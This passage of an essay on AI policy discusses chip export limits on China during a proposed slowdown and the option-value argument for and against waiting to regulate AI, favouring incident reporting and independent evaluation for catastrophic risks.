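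Amodei's safeguards against China could make such an agreement harder to reach. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment during any slowdown. That would protect the American lead, but it would also give Beijing a reason to see pacing as a way to hold China back.

### The same argument against AI laws

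Option value can also count against regulating AI. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a real option too. They can pass a law now or wait to see which problems arise. A premature law may fit the technology badly, and existing rules on consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination already apply to AI.

The argument works well for detailed rules about repairable harms. Companies that redesign their products to comply can't recover the money if lawmakers later repeal the rule, and a year's experience may show which rule was needed. The argument is much weaker for irreparable harms, because a catastrophe, unlike a law, can't be reversed. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* describes three possible outcomes: the fears prove exaggerated, a survivable disaster leads to strict regulation, or something catastrophic happens. Waiting to see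 where problems arise works in the first two cases. Britain tightened its drug controls in the 1960s after thalidomide, which it could do only because it had survived the disaster.

Laws also take time to pass, so a government may have to start before the evidence arrives, like the authority whose equipment took five years to build. It could pass a law that gives an agency the power to halt training but lets the agency use that power only after a specified warning sign appears.

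Rinehart himself writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. That favours passing some laws now, such as requirements to report serious incidents and to admit independent evaluators. These laws would let a government learn sooner whether it needs stricter rules, and lawmakers could repeal them with little loss if it didn't.
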